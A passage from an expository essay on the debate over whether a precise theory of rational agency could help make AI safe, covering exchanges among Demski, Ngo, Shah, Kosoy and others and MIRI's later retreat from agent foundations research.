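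Demski defended the starting point itself by arguing that Bayesian decision theory, which is more basic than AIXI, is already fairly useful. A gambler can choose a quantity to care about, such as money, estimate the probabilities and compare expected values. Probability theory, which grew out of gambling, is extremely useful to statisticians and as a looser guide to everyday reasoning. AIXI adds a way to measure simplicity, which Demski also considered very fruitful, though he expected Ngo to disagree.

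He acknowledged that taking expected values doesn't always serve people well, and gave Kelly betting as an alternative. Suppose someone can repeatedly bet at even odds on a coin that lands their way 60% of the time. To maximise expected money, they should stake everything on every toss, which leaves them with a 99.4% chance of being broke after ten tosses. Under the Kelly rule, they stake 20% of what they have each time, and their wealth typically grows by about 2% a toss. The naive ideal works terribly when pushed to the extreme, as Ngo would predict. But the Kelly rule still fits the theory, because it also maximises an expected value, that of the logarithm of wealth.

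Probability theory seems to be Demski's best example. It requires certainty about every logical consequence, which nobody can achieve, but it is useful anyway. So an ideal can be out of reach without being incoherent. But statisticians use the theory on small problems they have set up themselves, and its success there doesn't show that AIXI is a sensible account of perfect intelligence in general. Demski pointed out that AIXI depends on the choice of programming language, and this is better evidence for Ngo's view than anything Ngo said about AIXItl. Ngo admitted that he had not yet made his argument thoroughly or compellingly, and said he was working on a post that would.

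### Later views

Demski kept trying to do for choices what logical induction does for beliefs. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) object that the dominant theories of rational choice assume logical omniscience, meaning that an agent can carry out every relevant calculation before it decides. Their agent instead faces a series of decisions and considers hypotheses that recommend actions and promise rewards. To count as rational, it must keep testing every efficiently computable hypothesis and follow those that deliver the rewards they promise. As in logical induction, the standard compares the agent with efficient competitors over the long run.

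Ngo later used this work himself. In early 2025, after leaving OpenAI, he sketched a theory of agents as coalitions of smaller agents that compete and cooperate. He hoped it would apply equally to parts of a mind, whole people, companies and countries. The smaller agents would settle their predictions in a market like the one in logical induction. They would choose actions by bidding for control, as in the framework of Oesterheld and colleagues, and settle their values by voting.

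Ngo still rejected the usual ideal of an agent that maximises a single expected value. Suppose Alice and Bob each care only about how many cakes they get, and they merge into one agent that maximises a weighted sum of their interests. If Alice's weight is 0.51 and Bob's is 0.49, Alice gets every cake. If the weights are equal, the merged agent is indifferent to who gets them, and the smallest bribe can sway it. Ngo preferred procedures that each party does best by following honestly, such as letting one cut the cake and the other choose.

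One commenter replied that two AIs would want a deal that neither could improve on without hurting the other. Such deals, the commenter argued, lead back to maximising a weighted sum, if necessary after tossing a coin. Ngo answered that real parties often can't verify each other's goals, and that one may have to hand the other complete power to get such a deal. He concluded that this setting needs a different conception of rationality.

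In the same discussion, a reader recalled that Ngo had once included agent foundations in a course on AI safety only as a compromise, and asked what had changed. Ngo said that developing his own theory had shown him how progress in the field could be valuable. He had previously focused on how it applied with infinite computing power, which he still didn't consider a very relevant setting. He was now more optimistic about it as the study of idealised interactions between many agents. In hindsight, he thought some of the best work, including logical induction, had dealt with both, but he had seen only the part about infinite computing power.

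Ngo went further in September or October 2025. Alex_Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, had defended doing agent foundations research without experiments, and an anonymous critic quoted Ngo's 2018 remarks against it. Ngo commented that he had changed his position dramatically and now basically endorsed "something very close to what I was calling 'rationality realism'". He thought people should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics, though in 2018 he had taken the opposite view of both. When someone asked him to explain the change, he had no full explanation.

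In the comment, Ngo was referring to the mindset in the 2018 essay, which he said he would have to reread to see exactly how close he now was. He didn't mention his 2020 redefinition. Judging by what he wrote earlier in 2025, his view had changed a lot on whether intelligence is lawful and much less on whether its infinite limit matters. He has since mentored a project that builds on logical induction. He also accepted a job doing agent foundations research at Resolution, an alignment organisation, partly because it took seriously the idea that there are deep theories of intelligence to discover. Resolution then withdrew the offer over his public political statements.

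Another of Alex_Altair's critics raised Ngo's old objection again, comparing agent foundations to string theory because it involves reasoning about extreme levels of intelligence that nobody can test. Alex_Altair replied that, as far as he knew, researchers such as Garrabrant, Demski and Ngo mostly did other work.

Demski does not assume that his idealised models describe existing AI. In the spring of 2025, a commenter suggested that large language models learn to do something between AIXI's style of prediction and logical induction. Demski doubted that they approximate either one internally. He thought a model that had only been through its initial training was more like a weighted collection of small circuits, with most of the weight on those that fit the data. Any learning the circuits do themselves, he thought, must be "highly computationally limited".

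## Whether an inexact theory of agency could help make AI safe

In his reply to Demski's review, Shah said that MIRI, and Demski in particular, seemed unusually confident of three things:

- Researchers can learn more than they already know about the rationality of ideal agents.
- With this knowledge, people will be able to build AI systems that they understand better than today's.
- The knowledge will come in time to affect real AI systems, either because the problem is unusually easy or because advanced AI is a long way off.

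Shah agreed that there was more to learn and somewhat agreed that it would help people build AI they understood, but he did not expect that knowledge to come in time. The best argument he could find for MIRI's confidence was realism about rationality, since an exact theory might improve both the abilities and the safety of AI, and perhaps lead directly to a design for AGI. He asked for an argument that did not need realism, and suggested that Demski might think current methods so dangerous that he saw no other way to reduce the risk, however unlikely this one was to work.

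Demski said this was the closest fit. He too was pessimistic about having the theory in time, but he was so pessimistic about managing without it that he worked as though it would come. He also thought his skills were best suited to that case. He said developers might well create capable AI "blindly", with a lot of processing power and enough tricks to avoid literally repeating evolution, or they might get stuck. Either way, he thought they would need a better understanding to align such systems with high confidence. He acknowledged that this understanding could also speed up the development of more capable AI.

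This reasoning depends on the alternatives being very poor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the theory has a 5% chance of arriving in time and working. If everything else together has a 1% chance of making AI safe, working on the theory makes sense, but if another approach has a 30% chance, the case is much weaker. Shah thought he and Demski did disagree about how dangerous the default was, but he set that aside. He thought they disagreed mainly about whether the theory would help people build AI they understood better.

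### Layers of abstraction

Shah based his argument on how groups of people build complicated things. They rely on abstractions, which are concepts or pieces of machinery that someone can use without thinking about how they work underneath. A programmer who writes *x* + *y* in Python can assume that the result will be the sum. In C, which is closer to the hardware, a programmer has to remember that a large sum may overflow the space reserved for it, but can still ignore how the machine adds individual bits. Groups need reliable abstractions even more than individuals do, because explaining every exception to colleagues takes a long time.

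Shah concluded that people can build on an abstraction only if it gives extremely precise and accurate predictions. It can have a complicated input, as the Price equation does, provided people can estimate that input well. His examples of good abstractions included levers and logic gates, the small circuits that compute "and", "or" and "not". Engineers could not have built search engines without logic gates, but explaining a search engine in terms of logic gates alone would be very hard because so many layers lie in between.

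Shah thought an inexact theory supports conclusions only about things directly connected to it. For example, natural selection explains in one step why overusing an antibiotic may weaken its effect, since the resistant bacteria survive and multiply. He believed that people can build things one level above an inexact theory but will find it very hard to build anything two or more levels above it. He also believed, with weak confidence, that real AGI systems are at least two levels above the theories MIRI works on and that those theories will always be inexact.

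Errors accumulate across layers. To use invented numbers again, if a design has five layers and each holds with probability 0.9 independently of the others, all five hold with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. That probability rises to about 0.995 if each layer holds with probability 0.999, and to 0.81 if there are only two layers at 0.9. Shah's argument is therefore strong when there are many layers or the theory is often wrong, and weaker when the theory is usually right and only two levels away.

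Shah was optimistic about other conceptual work on AI safety, although it is no more exact. Researchers who think about the safety of machine learning already discuss the systems they want to make safe, so a single inexact layer may be enough. He later applied the same standard to one of MIRI's own examples of deconfusion, which was correcting the once common belief that people could just unplug a dangerous AI. He thought this correction was important and great because the belief is directly about AI safety.

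Shah first said his crux with Demski was whether agency has a counterpart to the theory of evolution. He then said he shouldn't have called it a crux, because changing his mind about it would be a significant update but wouldn't change his view of whether extra work at MIRI was more valuable. He restated the crux as whether there is a theory of rationality precise enough to build hierarchies of abstraction on. He guessed that there isn't, and supposed that Demski would guess that there is. Demski liked this framing, agreed with the crux and said he might reply in more detail. Another reader later asked him whether he had, but no one answered in the thread.

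### Kin selection, security and faulty transistors

Demski had already answered a shorter version of the argument. One of his examples was kin selection, a significant theory that biologists built on the concept of fitness to explain why animals help their relatives. In the theory's simplest form, a gene for helping spreads when *r* × *b* is greater than *c*, where *c* is the number of offspring the helper loses, *b* the number the relative gains, and *r* how closely the two are related. For full siblings *r* is 1/2, so the gene can spread if the helper loses one offspring and the sibling gains more than two. Shah admitted that he had been ignoring theories of this sort. But kin selection may be only one level above fitness, so it doesn't settle whether people can build further levels.

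Demski also proposed a different way to become confident that a system is safe, based on computer security. Security engineers look for an argument that depends on few assumptions, each of which is very likely to be true. They don't need a model that predicts everything accurately. They don't usually need an exact model of the attacker either, and a system that relies on one is probably less secure. The designers of a bank's encryption, for instance, assume that the keys stay secret and that certain mathematical problems are too hard for anyone to solve, rather than trying to guess what each thief will do.

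Shah replied that the few assumptions have to be about the system people actually build. If that system is at least one level above an inexact theory, it will be hard even to state the right assumptions and nearly impossible to be very confident in them. This is a serious difficulty for machine learning, because nobody can check that a trained neural network has the intended goal in the way a cryptographer can read a program and check that it uses the intended cipher.

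Filan thought people build useful things on theories far less exact than Shah required. He gave companies as one example, recalling that management advice had significantly raised productivity in developing countries. Another was the United States, whose founders argued at length about how a state could secure individual liberty. He conceded that neither companies nor governments are reliable enough for someone with Yudkowsky's standards of security. Shah said both were one level above their theories.

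Filan then made the better reply that errors in one layer need not ruin the next. A computer can keep working when some of its transistors fail, because the layers above allow for a limited number of failures. Similarly, an economist may have a good model of a market even though individuals in it act irrationally, as long as their mistakes are uncorrelated. If each layer in the five-layer example had three independent copies and followed the majority, it would hold with probability 0.972 instead of 0.9, and all five would hold with probability 0.87 instead of 0.59. But designers can rely on this only if they know roughly how often the parts fail and whether they fail together.

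Shah agreed that a theory with known margins of error would be easier to build on, but he would be surprised if theories of agency came with margins narrow enough to be useful. As far as he knew, theories of how well deep learning generalises had no margins that narrow, except in special cases that excluded its main successes.

Filan and Shah came closest to agreement in their worry about machine learning. Filan pointed out that a theory has levels below it as well as above. Someone could use logical induction to construct a decision theory, then use that to make several agents behave well together. To run any of this, they would also need a machine learning algorithm, numerical software and a computer. Filan was mostly unworried about these lower levels, except for machine learning, which often lacked a good theory. Shah answered that machine learning was basically the only one that worried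 him. As he understood MIRI's plan, its theory would change how researchers do machine learning, and this would lead to safe AGI. If MIRI instead hoped to avoid machine learning altogether, he would ask when its theory would account for how much computation it needed.

Shah thought doctors would have discovered the problem with antibiotics without the theory of evolution, but he conceded that it would have taken longer and more people would have died. So an inexact theory can help when people have to get everything right the first time. If AI becomes dangerous in a sudden jump, researchers can learn less from experiments beforehand, and the alternatives to MIRI's approach look worse. Shah still wasn't convinced that MIRI's approach was right.

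### Birds, aircraft and cryptography

Kosoy defended a more ambitious position, that safety requires the most abstract part of the theory. Ngo had said in 2018 that mathematical models of evolution are certainly true but don't help anyone build better birds. Kosoy answered that they might help someone build better evolutions. Ngo replied that people wanted better birds. He said an abstract theory of evolution might show that species evolve faster when predators are around, and the equivalent for intelligence would be that agents achieve less when other agents oppose them. He did not think conclusions like these were very useful for safety.

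Kosoy thought birds were a confusing example, because improving a bird means modifying a messy system that already exists. A car is a better comparison. Engineers who design one from scratch need mechanics, chemistry and thermodynamics, especially if they want to prevent explosions too rare to show up in affordable tests.

In a review of Ngo's essay, Kosoy described science as a tower, with fundamental physics near the bottom and chemistry, biology and economics on higher floors. The higher floors are messier because they deal with more specific things. A theory of planets in general can be simpler than a description of the Earth, which must include the details that distinguish it from other planets. Scientists use mathematics on every floor, but higher up their models are less accurate or need more measurements. Discoveries on one floor can also help scientists on the floors above and below.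 Physicists needed to understand large objects before they could understand atoms, and what they learned about atoms then helped them predict the properties of materials.

Kosoy described a separate set of levels for intelligence. The bottom level is a general theory of rationality, which includes AIXI and broad limits on computation. Further levels cover a particular kind of computer, its sensors, its goals and its physical surroundings. Which levels a safety engineer needs depends on the danger, just as an aircraft designer needs mechanics to keep the wings from breaking and chemistry to keep the fuel from exploding. Kosoy traced the danger from AI to Goodhart's curse, a very general property of optimisation. An agent that optimises hard for an imperfect measure of what people want tends to find the cases where the measure is most wrong. Since this doesn't depend on any particular hardware,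 Kosoy concluded that people need the bottom level to deal with it.

The conclusion doesn't fully follow. A general theory may explain why it is dangerous to optimise for a flawed goal, but which flawed goal a particular network acquires depends on its data and training. Explaining that would take more specific theories built on the general one, and Kosoy agreed that people would need those too.

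The comparison with cryptography is more persuasive because it describes how an abstract theory came to matter in practice. Kosoy said that someone in the 1960s could have called cryptography a messy subject in which theory was nearly useless. Claude Shannon had already produced a mathematical theory of it, but it ignored limits on computing power. Cryptographers still can't prove outright that most of their methods are secure, but they can prove that anyone who broke a given method could also solve a problem that experts believe is hard. The security of many methods therefore depends on a few conjectures, some of which have a lot of evidence behind them.

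Kosoy hoped for something similar in AI, and in 2020 described three possible outcomes. The best would be a mathematical definition of alignment and a practical algorithm with a proof, or very strong evidence, that it meets the definition. Failing that, researchers might prove that an impractical algorithm is aligned and design a practical one by analogy. Deep Q-learning was developed in a similar way from Q-learning, a method of learning from rewards that provably converges on the best behaviour under certain conditions. Deep Q-learning uses neural networks and works on much larger problems, but has no known guarantee of convergence. The least ambitious outcome would be a rigorous account of every way alignment can fail, with informal arguments that an algorithm avoids them all. Kosoy said that a sane civilisation would wait for the best outcome, but that ours should use whatever is ready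 when competing projects become too dangerous to ignore.

Shah was more optimistic about these plans than about MIRI's research, because the plans concern the AI system that people would eventually build. He therefore objected less to mathematical theory itself than to its distance from real systems. As far as he could tell, MIRI's work did not contribute directly to any of the plans, but Kosoy thought some of it did. For example, an AI that learns from a user has to translate what the user knows into its own point of view, and Kosoy expected a theory of counterfactuals to help with this.

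### How Rice and Manheim sorted the arguments

In 2020 Issa Rice, who posts as riceissa, tried to work out what the two sides disagreed about. In *Something like realism about rationality*, Rice divided Shah's argument into its premises and guessed who would reject each one. Demski would probably deny that theories of agency must always be imprecise, since he had accepted Shah's crux. Yudkowsky and Soares seemed more likely to deny that an imprecise theory is so hard to build on.

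Rice's post that year defined a precise theory as one that can support two or more levels, and Rice and Manheim kept this definition in 2022. It makes Shah's claim about imprecise theories true by definition. That leaves open whether theories of agency will be precise in this sense, and how far they are from real AI systems. One commenter on the post objected that a good theory also loses accuracy at every level, but has the advantage that people can tell how much. On this view, economists do better with perfectly rational agents than with more realistic ones because they can begin to estimate how wrong the simple model is. The objection supports Filan's point about margins of error.

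Rice and Manheim also separated a modest case for the research from the cases for making it the top priority. The modest case is that it produces some knowledge useful for safety. Wei Dai, for instance, argued that decision theory helps people understand how an AI with a flawed way of making decisions might fail, without claiming that it matters more than other work. To justify giving the research priority, its supporters have to show that AI safety matters, that work on the safety of machine learning is unlikely to succeed, and that a theory of agency can be found that would help. A critic can therefore agree that the theory would do everything Demski hopes and still prefer other research. Demski and Shah had set aside the question of which research should take priority.

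Rice and Manheim collected objections, including one from Daniel Dewey, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, who doubted that even a precise theory would help. He noted that AIXI did not seem to have been applicable to real AI systems, and thought that similar theories might need too much computation to be practical. Wei Dai had stopped working on decision theory partly because it might advance AI capabilities more than AI safety.

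Ngo told Rice that he was very excited about deconfusion and about imprecise theories of intelligence, but still didn't expect precise technical research to be the way to find them. Another commenter argued that Rice had set the bar too high, because agent foundations can deserve priority without making AI safe by itself, if it is a necessary part of the solution that mainstream AI researchers won't supply. This is a fair defence, but it only helps if the theory can be combined with what the mainstream does supply.

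### What became of MIRI's research

Developers have since built the most capable AI in much the way Demski thought they might. They train large neural networks on enormous amounts of text and then on tasks with rewards, and find out what a network has learned mostly by testing it afterwards. The approach has not stalled, though he thought it might. MIRI (2024) reported in a strategy update that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, and had made it seem more plausible that dangerous AGI would need few or no further advances in algorithms. Demski was right about capabilities, but this makes it harder to believe that the theory will come in time, and makes Shah's worry about machine learning more pressing.

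Agent foundations had already stopped being MIRI's main focus when Demski wrote his review. According to MIRI, it was the main focus from 2013 until 2017, when the organisation turned to research projects that involved more engineering. In December 2020, Soares wrote that this newer effort had "largely failed". MIRI kept its Agent Foundations team the same size in 2021 and 2022 and did not try to expand it. In 2023 it decided to campaign for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans, and research was likely to be a lower priority than policy and communications.

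MIRI defended the change with reasoning much like Demski's. It said its policy efforts were very unlikely to succeed, but every other plan it knew of was even less likely to work. Lisa Thiergart, of MIRI's staff, dissented in a footnote. She thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term, and suggested using its experience in agent foundations to develop theoretical frameworks that could support regulation.

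The team left at the end of June 2024. MIRI (2024) said that its leaders had considered changing the team's focus or sponsoring it as an independent group, but decided that "parting ways made the most sense". A staff member explained that the leaders no longer had enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it, though the staff member thought the work did more good than harm. That August, Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that he had been out of work for a little over a month and had not yet found funding. Some former members applied for grants through a new network, AFFINE, which received only small amounts.

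One reader found the decision odd, since the point of a pause is to use the extra time, and MIRI still thought someone had to solve alignment. The main objection to agent foundations that Shah and Demski shared was that it would come too late, and a long enough pause would remove that objection. In December, MIRI (2024) wrote that it still supported some alignment research, but that an extinction-level catastrophe was extremely likely unless governments acted together to suspend work on the most advanced AI.

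MIRI's decision is better evidence about timing than about whether the theory would help if it existed. During the organisation's 2025 fundraiser, an employee, speaking personally, called the team a clear success for its time and said its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency (MIRI 2025). If so, the research achieved some of the deconfusion Demski wanted, but Shah had asked for more, a theory that changes how people build machine learning systems.
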